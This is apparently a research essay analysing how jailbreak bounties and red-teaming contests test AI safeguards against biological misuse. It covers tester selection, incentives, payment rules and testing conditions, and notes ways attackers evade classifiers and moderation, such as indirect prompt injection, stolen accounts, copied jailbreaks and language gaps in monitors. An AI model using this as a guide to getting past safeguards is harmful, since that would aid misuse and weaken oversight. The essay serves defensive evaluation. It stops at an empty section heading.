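Anthropic's 2026 report describes five cases related to biological weapons, which Anthropic believes are the first such evidence published by a private company. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Their projects included making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and redesigning toxins, and the results could have been used in medicine or weapons. In all five cases, they had bypassed Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use its models. Claude's classifiers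 blocked the requests they were designed to block, but three of the projects were largely outside what the classifiers were designed to cover.

The five people in the public record on biology were all trained scientists, a group that Clymer and colleagues' safety case leaves out. A state-backed virologist also has colleagues and a laboratory, and so is a poor guide to how a novice would behave.

The best evidence about groups that clearly intended mass murder predates chatbots. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Its earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight. The sect had thousands of members, ample money and recruits with scientific training. From 1990 it also tried to make and spread biological weapons, including botulinum toxin and anthrax,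 but these attempts caused no known deaths.

The sect kept going for about five years despite repeated failure. In the earlier invented example, attackers' available time was exponentially distributed with a mean of 60 days, so fewer than one attacker in ten trillion would continue for that long. A developer who chose that distribution because it described fraudsters well could badly underestimate a group like Aum, against which a safeguard that adds 60 days of work would give very little protection.

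Aum had money, time and trained staff but failed to produce a working biological weapon, so an attacker with years to spend may still fail for technical reasons. We can't tell from Aum's history whether uplift from a modern AI model would have solved its problems. Aum is well known because it eventually killed people. Groups that lost interest after a few months left much less evidence, so Aum's persistence may be unusual even among groups with similar aims.

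### Attackers missing from the data

A provider's records can misrepresent the people who misuse its model, because some attackers are easier to detect than others. Suppose that 1,000 careless attackers and 100 careful ones use a model, and that the provider catches 80% of the careless attackers and 10% of the careful ones. Its records will contain 800 careless attackers and 10 careful ones. Careful attackers are about 9% of all attackers in this example but only about 1% of those in the records.

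Real attackers can hide their activity from AI providers in several ways. The virologists' platform sent its customers' requests through a service that did not retain their content. Anthropic discovered it after blocking a request that would normally have gone through the platform, and might otherwise have learned about it much later or not at all. Providers also cannot see what people do with models they run on their own computers. The Chinese military researcher who used Claude for targeting software was running a second model that way. Anthropic regards openly stated malice as a sign that an attacker is not very sophisticated.

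Publication adds a bias in the other direction. Companies write about interesting cases, so their reports probably contain more ingenious attackers than their full records do. Nobody outside the companies can tell how far the two biases offset each other. Even the number of attackers is uncertain, because accounts don't correspond one-to-one with people. One of Anthropic's biology cases involved an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, while a Russian team working on armed drones had nine accounts.

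More data on common crimes would not show how people behave when they attempt rare ones. Fraudsters make many attempts and care about their costs, so a delay that cuts into their profits may persuade them to stop or go elsewhere. Someone planning a mass killing may need to succeed only once and may not care about the cost, so a provider could study 10,000 scams and still know almost nothing about how long that person would keep trying.

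### Four types of attacker compared

In the table below, D marks an entry based on at least one documented case, and J marks a judgement. A documented case shows that such attackers exist, but not that they are typical of their type.

| | Skill | Persistence | Resources | Aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-skill opportunists | Few technical skills, with the model making up for some of the lack (D) | Likely to give up or change models after a few refusals (J) | Free or cheap accounts (J) | Fraud and extortion (D) |
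| Organised criminals | Mixed, with some running largely automated break-ins (D) | Weeks on a campaign, changing keys as needed (D) | Stolen keys and rented servers (D) | Theft, fraud and extortion (D) |
| State groups | High in some cases, including GTG-1002 (D) | Long campaigns (D), probably lasting years if the state wants them to (J) | Custom software and pooled accounts (D) | Espionage and influence (D) |
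| Determined lone actors | Enough for one activist to break into 14 organisations (D), but unknown for biology and chemistry | A month in the activist's case (D), possibly years for someone planning mass murder (J) | Stolen keys in the activist's case (D), otherwise probably small budgets (J) | Exposing political opponents in the activist's case (D), mass murder in rare cases (J) |

A novice trying to make a biological weapon might have the skill described in the table's first row and the persistence described in its last. Safeguards such as Anthropic's classifiers exist largely to stop such people, but the published cases include no such novice.

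## Who takes part in these tests, and who is missing?

A developer can't recruit people who want to commit mass murder, so it has to test its safeguards with other people. Those people choose to take part, and the organisers choose whom to admit. These choices make the testers very different from both the general public and attackers.

### From hearing about a test to filing a report

People can only take part in a test they have heard about. Anthropic ran its Constitutional Classifiers bounty through HackerOne, which mainly reaches people who already look for software flaws. Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems, has hosted official contests at events such as the Black Hat security conference (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, 2025). A chemist with no interest in computer security would probably never hear of either.

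Interviews give some idea of who does this work and why. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who deliberately got language models to produce harmful or unwanted output. They had a variety of jobs, since formal red teams for language models barely existed at the time. Mulla and colleagues cite the study as evidence that such people treat each prompt as a new puzzle. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) covers people who research red teaming. Some became interested after seeing users get past safeguards and share the conversations online. Others wanted to fill technical gaps or make models safer, or were responding to their organisations' priorities. These motives differ from an attacker's, but interview studies are likely to miss attackers because people planning a crime have good reason to refuse to take part.

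The organisers then decide who is eligible. For the Anthropic bounty, Sharma and colleagues considered applicants' experience and how much time they could offer. They invited university professors, contractors who attacked language models for a living and motivated newcomers. Selecting for time and experience should produce a stronger group of testers than picking at random.

Eligibility rules can exclude people because of where they live. A bounty with the same geographical restrictions as Anthropic's models would have excluded everyone in the company's five biology cases.

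Eligible people must also accept the terms. A non-disclosure agreement is a small sacrifice for a consultant but a much larger one for someone whose reputation depends on publishing jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues credit a well-known universal jailbreak, "God-Mode", to someone using the name Pliny. People who publish such work may be among the most skilled jailbreakers and also among the least willing to sign. To learn how much talent the terms drive away, an organiser would have to record who declined and ask them why.

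Many people who sign up do very little. Only 183 of Anthropic's 405 invitees (45%) became active. The proportion was similar in a ten-day contest that HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran in September 2025. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 217 of the contest's 504 registrants (43%) were active. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counted testers as active if they had made enough attempts, even if none succeeded, while the contest counted only players who had solved at least one of its 11 challenges.

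Finally, testers don't submit everything they try, and some submit nothing. Anthropic received 113 reports, so at least 70 of its 183 active testers never filed one. In a contest that Gray Swan held in late 2025, entrants could see the result of an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts, of which entrants submitted roughly a quarter. The judges accepted 8,648, which is 13% of the submissions but only 3% of the attempts, so a success rate based on submissions alone would have been about four times as high.

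### Which entrants count

The final challenge in the HackerOne and Hack The Box contest had several layers of defence, and 74 players solved it. That is 15% of registrants, 34% of active players, or 44% of the 170 active players who opened the challenge. The last figure is the most useful for judging how the defence would do against people who actually attack it, but it excludes anyone who opened the final challenge without solving another.

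In Bozdemir and colleagues' data, the median active player solved ten of the 11 challenges, and 72 players solved them all. Those 72 were a small share of everyone who registered but a third of active players, so the figures only partly support the paper's claim that only a small group of highly skilled players got through the harder defences.

Skill still mattered. Of the 124 players who solved at least ten challenges, 73 solved the final one, compared with one of the other 93. This slightly exaggerates the gap, because the final challenge counts towards the ten. A contest that attracted only the weaker players would have made the final defence look almost unbreakable.

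### A few people do most of the work

Effort varies even more than skill. Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 Crucible users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users made 128 attempts on average, but the median was 18, and one user made 37,698, nearly 18% of the total. About 41% of users never solved a challenge.

The largest of these contests was one that Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025 with sponsors including the UK's AI Security Institute. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents (models that can use software tools) to break their own rules. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), over 62,000 attempts succeeded, and the prize pool was $171,800. That averages about 900 attempts and 31 successes per person, but the differences between participants may have been as large as those on Crucible.

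In the late-2025 contest, 464 entrants attacked agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails and web pages. This is a different problem from stopping a user who asks for dangerous help, but it is still useful evidence about who makes the attempts in an open contest. The top 50 entrants, about 11%, accounted for roughly 88% of both the attempts and the successes. They made around 4,800 attempts each, while the others averaged about 80.

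If the same 50 people led on both counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else. They may have won mostly by trying more often, although they may also have chosen harder targets. But the most valuable discoveries came from very few people. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios, and four of these families each came from a single entrant. One entrant's family of attacks included 63 successes and worked in 21 of the contest's 41 scenarios, against nine models. If that person had not entered the three-week contest, the organizers might have missed the whole family.

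This makes the total hours from a test hard to interpret. If effort in Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers bounty had been as concentrated as in the late-2025 contest, about 20 of the 183 active testers would have done 88% of the estimated 4,720 hours, or more than 200 hours each. The other 163 would have averaged about three and a half hours, and few testers would have been close to the overall mean of 26. The real distribution was probably less extreme, since Anthropic had selected people with time to spare and counted only active testers. But "thousands of hours" can mean a few people working very hard or many people trying briefly, and these give different information about an attacker who keeps going for months.

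Few testers automate their attacks. Mulla and colleagues put the share using automation on Crucible at 5.2%, but they call this a share of users in one place and a share of attacks in another. It is probably the share of pairings between a user and a challenge, since 347 of about 6,600 involved automation. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

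Automation may not fully explain the higher success rate of automated sessions. People who can write the necessary software may be better attackers anyway. Persistence could also account for part of the difference, because the researchers' initial rules labelled every session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and every session with ten or fewer as manual. Whatever the cause, a group of people typing prompts by hand poorly represents an organisation like the AI company that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests in search of a technique that worked.

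Repeating a contest could make up for some of these weaknesses. Gray Swan held five more rounds of its late-2025 contest between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Entrants who return for each round get more practice than a one-off test allows. But if the same few people do most of the testing every time, six rounds provide much less variety than six separate groups of testers would.

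### Better at jailbreaking, worse at other things

Many testers are probably far better at jailbreaking than a typical attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the Institute's experts needed more than seven hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It did not measure this, but its judgement is plausible because these experts attack safeguards for a living and have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested.

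If finding a jailbreak were the attacker's only difficulty, such testers would be a good conservative proxy. But selection for jailbreaking does nothing to make testers better at other things that an attacker may be good at:

- **Scientific knowledge.** Someone who has worked with dangerous materials may know which parts of a project would look innocent on their own and which missing details matter. A professional jailbreaker may not know enough to ask.
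- **Languages.** The Institute warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language that a weaker monitoring model does not. A group of testers who all work in the same few languages could miss a weakness that is obvious to a speaker of another.
- **Criminal contacts.** Some attackers can get stolen access keys or pools of fraudulent accounts. A skilled tester with one legitimate account can't show how much these would help.
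- **Long-term commitment.** A bounty can select people who have two free months, but it can't select people who will devote years to causing a disaster.

Some attacks may need an unusual combination of skills. If one tester in 50 has the relevant laboratory experience, one in 50 speaks a language that the safeguard handles badly, and the two skills are unrelated, only one tester in 2,500 will have both. A group of 183 testers would then have about a 7% chance of including at least one such person, even if they were chosen for their skill at jailbreaking.

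Attackers can also make up for their weaknesses more easily than testers can. An attacker who is a scientist but bad at jailbreaking may be able to copy someone else's jailbreak in an afternoon, while a tester who is good at jailbreaking can't gain ten years of laboratory experience during a two-month bounty. A developer could hire a scientist to work with the jailbreakers, but an open contest usually doesn't arrange such partnerships.

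Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers represented only a subset of potential adversaries. Such a subset can overstate or understate the danger, depending on what stops a given attacker. Testers chosen for their jailbreaking skill are likely to make the safeguard look weaker than it is against a novice who works alone and has no jailbreak to copy, but they may make it look stronger than it is against an experienced scientist or anyone whose main advantage is access to stolen accounts.

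### The chance of including a rare talent

Even on jailbreaking skill alone, a small group can miss what a large population will find. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has the skill needed to defeat a particular safeguard. If *n* testers are a random sample, the chance that at least one of them has the skill is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ.

Suppose one person in 1,000 has a rare jailbreaking skill. A random sample of 183 people, the number of testers in Anthropic's first bounty, would have a 17% chance of including at least one person with that skill. For 339 people, the number in its public demo, the chance would be 29%. The sample would need 693 people for a 50% chance and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A pool of 100,000 people would contain about 100 with the skill. Most of them would probably not want to hurt anyone, but any of them could publish a jailbreak that others then use.

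Testers are not a random sample, and recruiting for skill can change the result completely. Suppose that a person with the rare skill is *r* times as likely to end up among the testers as a person without it. The share of testers who have the skill is then

0.001*r* / (0.001*r* + 0.999).

The chance of including at least one such person changes as follows:

| How likely a skilled person is to take part, compared with others | Share of testers with the skill | Chance of at least one among 183 | Chance of at least one among 339 |
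|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 1 in 2,000 | 9% | 16% |
| Equally likely | 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 29% |
| 3 times as likely | about 1 in 330 | 42% | 64% |
| 10 times as likely | about 1 in 100 | 84% | 97% |

A bounty that pays well and screens applicants for experience could plausibly be in the last row, while one whose terms put off the best jailbreakers could be in the first. An organiser who can already identify the best jailbreakers can do better still by hiring them directly, and may then need only a handful of testers. This works only if those people have a record, such as earlier bounties or published jailbreaks. It would miss a talented person who has never entered a contest.

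A test that includes a skilled person may still miss the jailbreak. If each skilled tester has a 50% chance of finding it before the test ends, the 84% in the table falls to about 60%. Even 50% may be too high, given how little time most participants spend. The formula also assumes that testers are independent. People who learned the same tricks from the same websites tend to miss the same jailbreaks, so 183 of them may find no more than a considerably smaller group of independent testers would.

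Nobody knows how common the skill needed for a universal jailbreak is. In the public demo, one of the 339 counted participants had a clear universal jailbreak. If those participants were a random sample of similar entrants, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about one in 13,000 to one in 60. At a rate of one in 339, a group of 183 similar testers would have a 58% chance of including no such person. Anthropic's first bounty could therefore have ended without a universal jailbreak by chance alone, even if its safeguard had been no stronger than the one in the demo.

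The problem gets worse as safeguards improve, because fewer people can defeat them. If only one person in 100,000 had the necessary skill, 183 testers would have about a 2% chance of including one, even if skilled people were ten times as likely as others to take part. A pool of 100,000 users would have a 63% chance of including one.

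## What do prizes and contracts lead testers to do?

Even a tester with the right skill will mostly use it on whatever earns money. Bounty hunters look for findings that meet the payment rule, which can take quite different work from completing the harmful task an attacker wants to finish.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer five biology questions in a new chat without setting off the moderation system. An attacker could use a different prompt for each question, or lead up to each one in a long conversation. An attacker with several accounts could also risk setting off the moderation system now and then. In these respects, winning the prize was harder than getting the answers would be for an attacker. But the tester could stop after five answers, while someone making a weapon would have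 many more questions, including some that arose only when something went wrong in the laboratory.

Testers also lose less from a wrong answer than attackers, who may lose weeks of work by acting on one. Clymer and colleagues consider imitating this by heavily penalising testers for each wrong submission, but in their main design testers can submit an answer every five minutes without penalty. The lack of a penalty errs on the side of caution, because it makes the test easier than the attack. But it also gives testers more reason to satisfy the grader than to check whether an answer is right, as the best reports in Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers bounty showed.

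### What the companies offer

Anthropic has raised its top reward with each round. OpenAI offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent, then the same amount for GPT-5 (OpenAI, *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025) and GPT-5.5. It doubled the reward in July 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

| Company and target | Top reward | What earns it | What a lesser result earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, prototype classifiers (2024) | $15,000 | A novel universal jailbreak | A share that depends on the number of questions answered |
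| Anthropic, public demo (2025) | $20,000 | Being first to clear eight levels with a universal jailbreak | $10,000 for being first to clear them by any means |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | $25,000 | A verified universal jailbreak | Not specified in the announcement |
| Anthropic, current programme | $35,000 | Each novel universal jailbreak | A share that depends on how detailed and accurate the answers are |
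| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (2025) | $25,000 | Being first to answer ten questions with one prompt | $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten with several prompts |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | $25,000 | Being first to answer five questions with one prompt | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |

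The amounts have risen, but the conditions have also changed, so the rows aren't directly comparable. For example, OpenAI halved the number of questions between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 and dropped the guaranteed prize for using several prompts.

### How payment rules steer the work

First-finder prizes turn a test into a race. If *n* equally good testers compete for a prize *P*, and the probability that one of them wins is *q*, each can expect to earn *qP*/*n*. With 100 testers, a 50% chance of a winner and a prize of $25,000, that is $125 each. A tester who suspects that someone else is ahead has good reason to stop, but an attacker doesn't, because a jailbreak works equally well for the second person who finds it. The organiser also learns less after someone wins, because testers who find other ways past the safeguard have little reason to report them.

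Anthropic's current programme avoids the race by paying for each novel jailbreak. But attackers don't need a new jailbreak, and copying a known one is usually easiest. When the round on Claude 3.7 Sonnet closed, Anthropic (2025) also invited reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and forums. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company promised to reply to these reports within seven days but did not explicitly promise payment. Testers therefore have the least financial incentive to look for the jailbreaks that unskilled attackers are most likely to use.

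All-or-nothing rules can keep organisers from learning about a nearly universal jailbreak. Suppose a tester has answered eight questions out of ten and expects the last two to take another 50 hours. If the tester has a 20% chance of winning $25,000, those hours are worth $100 each, and most people would carry on. At a 2% chance they are worth $10 each, and many would give up. If the tester then reports nothing, the organiser doesn't find out that the jailbreak answers most of its questions. OpenAI's discretionary awards reduce this problem only for testers who expect the award to justify writing the report.

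Organisers who pay for every finding can instead attract too many unreliable reports. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reported that the open-source software project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after receiving a growing number of them, many written with AI. Paying more for good evidence can discourage such reports. OpenAI now adds 15% to its rewards for software flaws if the researcher supplies a reproducible demonstration. Anthropic's own software bounty pays nothing for a report too vague to reproduce.

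Payment rules can also divide work that an attacker would combine. At launch, OpenAI's (2026) public safety bounty covered ways of evading account bans but left jailbreaks to its private campaigns. A tester could earn money for either without showing that the two worked together. The private campaigns partly address this by disqualifying prompts that trigger moderation. Clymer and colleagues go further by basing testers' pay on the total effort and expense of evasion, including the time that bans would add, so testers have a reason to avoid detection as well as refusals.

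A developer could instead pay according to how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, which has four components:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do
- how many different tasks it works on
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could discover or obtain it

The scale measures severity, and Anthropic's post does not attach rewards to it. If a developer did, the first two components would bring testers' goals closer to attackers'. The fourth, discoverability, would cause problems because a jailbreak scores zero on it if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. A tester who spent months on a jailbreak would then earn less than someone who found an equally harmful one in an afternoon, and keeping a finding secret could reduce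 the reward for it.

### Uncertain pay and lost publicity

Testers who don't know how an organiser will grade their work have to discount the advertised reward. Anthropic decides whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information by its "sole criteria and discretion". A tester who thinks there is a 50% chance of a favourable decision should value a $35,000 reward at $17,500, and at less than that if they might not find a jailbreak at all.

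Publishing decisions on reports would reduce this uncertainty. The Forum essay criticizes OpenAI for not disclosing which reports to its public safety bounty it has accepted or rejected. At the time of writing, the average payment over three months was $250, the minimum. According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but outsiders can't rule out stingy grading. The figures don't cover the private jailbreak bounties, so they are only weak evidence about how those pay.

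Non-disclosure terms take away another reward, publicity for testers' findings. Participants in Anthropic's programme may say they took part, but they need the company's permission to describe a jailbreak even after it has been fixed. For testers who care about their reputation, the money has to make up for the lost publicity. OpenAI has started to offer a private substitute for reputation in its software bounty, a five-tier loyalty scheme that gives larger bonuses to regular contributors, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

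### What testers earn per hour

Anthropic paid testers $95,000 in its first bounty, all of it for partial results. The mean estimate of their time was 4,720 hours, which works out to about $20 an hour, or between $13 and $29 across the 90% interval for the hours. The headline figures were a top prize of $15,000 and more than 3,000 hours of testing. One full prize spread over 3,000 hours would be only $5 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage. For the public demo, Anthropic paid $55,000 for an estimated 3,700 hours, or about $15 an hour.

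These averages may not be close to what any individual tester earned. In the demo, four winning entries shared all the money, an average of $13,750 each, and everyone else earned nothing. A professional deciding whether to take part would consider the probability of winning and what the same hours could earn elsewhere. If the chance of winning a reward *R* is *p*, and other work pays *w* an hour, the bounty is worth at most *pR*/*w* hours of effort. The table below assumes an invented rate of $100 an hour for other work.

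| Chance of winning | $15,000 reward | $25,000 reward | $35,000 reward | $50,000 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 hours | 125 hours | 175 hours | 250 hours |
| 10% | 15 hours | 25 hours | 35 hours | 50 hours |
| 1% | 1.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.5 hours | 5 hours |

This professional would have needed about a 17% chance of winning the full prize to justify spending 26 hours on Anthropic's first bounty, as the average active tester did. Doubling the reward, as OpenAI did, doubles the hours worth spending only if the safeguard hasn't become harder to break. If the chance of success has halved, the larger prize justifies no more hours than the smaller one did.

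Skilled people can also pursue other prizes. OpenAI raised its rewards for software flaws in November 2026. In one of its illustrative examples, a flaw that lets someone take over a ChatGPT account with one click would now earn $51,577 instead of $6,500. The new amount is slightly more than OpenAI's reward for a universal biological jailbreak. The two jobs require different skills, but someone who has both may well choose to look for software flaws.

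People don't work only for money, however. Participants in Anthropic's demo spent the first two days attacking it with no prize on offer. Some people enjoy the puzzle or want to be known for solving it, and a low hourly wage may not deter them. But a tester who has found a promising trick may not want to spend three weeks making it work on the last difficult question, while an attacker may tolerate any amount of boredom to get the answer. Low pay is most likely to drive away testers who are good enough to have well-paid alternatives, and to leave undone the dull work that nobody would do for fun.

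### Why testers may hold back

Clymer and colleagues worry that testers will become bored and stop looking for new attacks. In bounties for software flaws, Maillart and colleagues found that hunters' returns fall the longer they search the same programme, which gives them a reason to switch to a new one that still has easy flaws to find. Companies' rules often encourage testers to move to newer systems too. OpenAI's software bounty will have bonus pools for newly launched features. Its biological bounty stopped covering GPT-5.5 on 27 July 2026, and Anthropic gives testers a free version of its latest model and classifiers to attack. The newest safeguards probably need the most testing. But attackers can keep using older models for as long as these remain available, as the bird flu researcher in Anthropic's threat report did, and testers may no longer have any financial reason to test those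 models.

Testers can also find a jailbreak and wait for a better offer. OpenAI's July increase applied to GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, so someone who had found a GPT-5.5 jailbreak in June and kept quiet could have claimed twice as much a few weeks later, provided that it still worked and nobody else had claimed the prize. Let *g* be the chance that the reward will double during the wait, and *d* the chance that the jailbreak will lose its value because someone else reports it or the developer repairs the weakness. Waiting pays if

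(1 − d)(1 + g) > 1.

If a tester is sure that the reward will double, waiting is worthwhile as long as *d* is below 50%. If the chance of doubling is only 20%, *d* has to be below about 17%.

Developers can influence both numbers. When OpenAI raised its software rewards, it applied the new rates to unpaid reports and paid the difference on those it had paid for in the previous 30 days. Under that policy, testers have no reason to delay a report if they expect a rise within a month, though they still do if they expect one in six months. The July announcement of the larger biological reward included no such promise.

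The risk that someone else will report a tester's finding first may be growing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports Anthropic's view that when one model can find a software flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. If the same is true of jailbreaks, testers will have less reason to hoard them. But most of the widely usable families of attacks in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest each came from a single entrant, and someone with a discovery that rare could hold it back with little risk of being beaten to it.

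When only the first finder wins a prize, a tester with two jailbreaks may find it especially tempting to hold one back. Once one jailbreak has won, the other is worth little on the current model but may win the whole prize on the next. If the tester withholds it, the developer would repair one weakness and release the new model with the other still in it.

Employees and shareholders have a different reason to hold back. Suppose an employee owns $500,000 of the company's shares, and reporting a serious jailbreak would delay a release and lower the share price by 2%. The report would cost the employee $10,000, so a bonus smaller than that would not make up for the loss. Few people would consciously hide a catastrophic weakness for $10,000, but the possible loss might affect whether they spend another week looking for one.

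### Do the proposed remedies work?

To deal with these problems, Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus that rises with the risk their results imply. It pays bounty entrants only for harmful requests that they get the model to answer. It also removes contractors who do much worse than the rest and avoids testers who own its shares or would gain substantially from a release.

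Paying for each answered request is clearly better than an all-or-nothing prize, because a tester who gets eight answers is still paid for them. It also produces the estimates of how much effort evasion takes, which the safety case needs. Testers will start with the easiest requests, but Clymer and colleagues allow this deliberately, since real attackers would have less choice. Paying per answer does little for someone who has worked for a month without getting one, and the flat wage is more useful in that case. A wage can keep a contractor at a tedious job, though the developer will find it hard to tell whether a contractor without results is trying hard.

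Removing the weakest performers is meant to solve that problem, but it could make the team worse. If every contractor had the same 20% chance of finding a jailbreak in any month, a developer who dropped everyone without a success after one month would lose about 80% of them through bad luck alone. A developer who waited three months would still lose about 51%. Contractors who knew this would avoid the slow or unusual approaches that a patient attacker has time to try. On a very strong safeguard, everyone might fail, so nobody would look worse than the rest and the threat of removal would motivate no one. The policy works best on weak safeguards, where contractors succeed often enough for the developer to tell skill from luck.

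The ban on red teamers holding shares removes an obvious conflict of interest but leaves others. A contractor usually wants to be hired again, which is a reason to work harder if the client values bad news and a reason not to if the client wants a quick release. The people who grade the results have similar interests. A developer with full discretion over what counts as a universal jailbreak saves money and gets a better safety result when it rejects a claim. An outside grader would help with this.

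### Can a price measure a safeguard's strength?

The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed measuring a system's security by the price at which someone will sell a working flaw in it. A developer could offer a small sum for a universal jailbreak and raise it until somebody sells. If nobody sells at $20,000 but someone does at $30,000, the lowest price a seller will accept lies between the two. Unlike a count of hours, this price reflects that an expert's hour is worth more than a beginner's, and the developer can compare it with an attacker's budget.

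The measure depends on sellers caring mainly about money. One entrant in Anthropic's demo produced a clear universal jailbreak while a $20,000 prize was on offer, so the price of such a jailbreak for that system was at most that much. It may have been far lower, since the winner might have done the same work for $500 or for nothing.

Unclaimed prizes are harder to interpret. Suppose a developer thinks its safeguard is equally likely to be weak or unbreakable. If the prize is large enough that someone would claim it 90% of the time when the safeguard is weak, an unclaimed prize reduces the chance that the safeguard is weak from 50% to about 9%. If the prize is so small that someone would claim it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 47%.

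A prize is informative only if people capable of winning it would have tried. They need to know about it, qualify for it, accept its terms, trust the organiser to pay and have enough time. The reward also has to be worth the work, given the risk of failure. Even if nobody gets a model to answer every question with one prompt, someone might still have been able to get most of them answered with several. When OpenAI doubled its original $25,000 reward, it did not disclose whether anyone had claimed it or how many people had tried, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguard had resisted a serious effort or the prize had been too small.

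OpenAI's unclaimed $50,000 reward doesn't show that a universal jailbreak is beyond the means of Clymer and colleagues' novice, who has less than $30,000. A seller can sell the same jailbreak many times. A hundred buyers paying $500 each would match the reward, and each would spend only a small part of a novice's budget. The developer should therefore compare its reward with the total a seller could earn from all buyers.

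Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets. The seller can keep selling copies after the developer buys one, but the developer can then fix the weakness, which makes the other copies worthless. This works only if the developer can find the seller before other buyers have got what they need. Jailbreaks shared privately between friends also have no price for the developer to monitor.

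## How do the rules for testers differ from the conditions attackers face?

Besides payment terms, testers accept rules of engagement, which set out what they may and may not do. Organisers write these rules to keep tests legal, safe and affordable, but the rules also change how hard the safeguard is to break. Testers who know the questions in advance have an easier job than attackers, which makes the safeguard look weaker than it is. A ban on using other people's accounts makes the job harder for testers than for some attackers, so the safeguard looks stronger than it is.

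The table lists the main differences, though few tests have all of them.

| Condition | Testers | Attackers | Breaking the safeguard in the test is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans | May be exempt, or lose only points | Lose the account | Easier |
| Target questions | Receive a fixed list | Have to work out what to ask | Easier |
| Order of questions | Can often start with the easiest | Need answers in the order the project requires | Easier |
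| Feedback | Often receive a score for each submission | May learn of a mistake only when something fails | Easier |
| Legal risk | Have the developer's permission | Risk arrest | Easier |
| Accounts | Use their own | Can use stolen or false ones | Harder |
| Existing jailbreaks | Usually earn money only for new ones | Can copy or buy them | Harder |
| Collaboration | Sign non-disclosure agreements | Can pool findings secretly | Harder |
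| Other models | Usually need every answer from the target model | Can combine several models | Harder |
| Illegal methods | May not use them | Can use them | Harder |
| Time | Often stop on a fixed date | Can continue indefinitely | Harder |

### Help that attackers don't get

Anthropic gives participants in its current bounty the biological questions they have to get answered, whereas an attacker has to work out which questions to ask.

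The bounty covers only jailbreaks of the classifiers. In its post on Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic describes classifiers as one layer among several, alongside access controls, safety training and offline monitoring. A jailbreak can therefore earn a bounty even if Anthropic's monitoring would have caught an ordinary user who relied on that jailbreak for weeks.

Testers can often choose what to attempt first. In the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, a contest from the mobile phone industry's trade association, GSMA, participants pick tasks from a category and try to complete as many as possible in a timed session. Suppose four requests take an hour each to get answered and a fifth takes 20 hours. A tester who starts with the easy requests can have four answers after four hours, while an attacker who needs the hard answer first will have none until hour 20, and will get none if they give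 up before then.

Clymer and colleagues describe three stricter alternatives to letting testers choose freely. A developer could assign requests in a random order, though attackers might follow a quite different one. It could model the order in which attackers would need the answers, and start testers at different points so that someone attempts the later requests. Or it could sort the requests into categories and score testers on their worst category, so that a tester with five answers in each of two categories and none in a third would score zero instead of ten.

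In their main design, Clymer and colleagues tell testers the score of each submission. They also consider giving testers the correct answers before they start. This would make the test even easier, but testers who work on the same requests for months will eventually know the answers anyway. The developer would then have to stop testers from giving the model an answer and having the model repeat it.

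Testers can also face fewer repairs to the safeguard than attackers do. The hypothetical developer repairs known weaknesses every 24 hours, and its experts judge that a novice can't use more than three answers a day. A novice with a universal jailbreak and 30 requests would therefore need ten days, during which the developer would make nine rounds of repairs. A tester with the same jailbreak might get all 30 answers in an afternoon. To correct for this, the developer also repairs the safeguard during the test after every three answers a tester obtains, so the tester faces nine rounds too.

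The developer sees every answer a tester submits, but it learns about an attacker's jailbreak only if a classifier flags it or somebody reports it. If the developer repairs every weakness that testers' submissions reveal, it could overestimate how well repairs work against an attacker who escapes notice.

### Methods that only attackers can use

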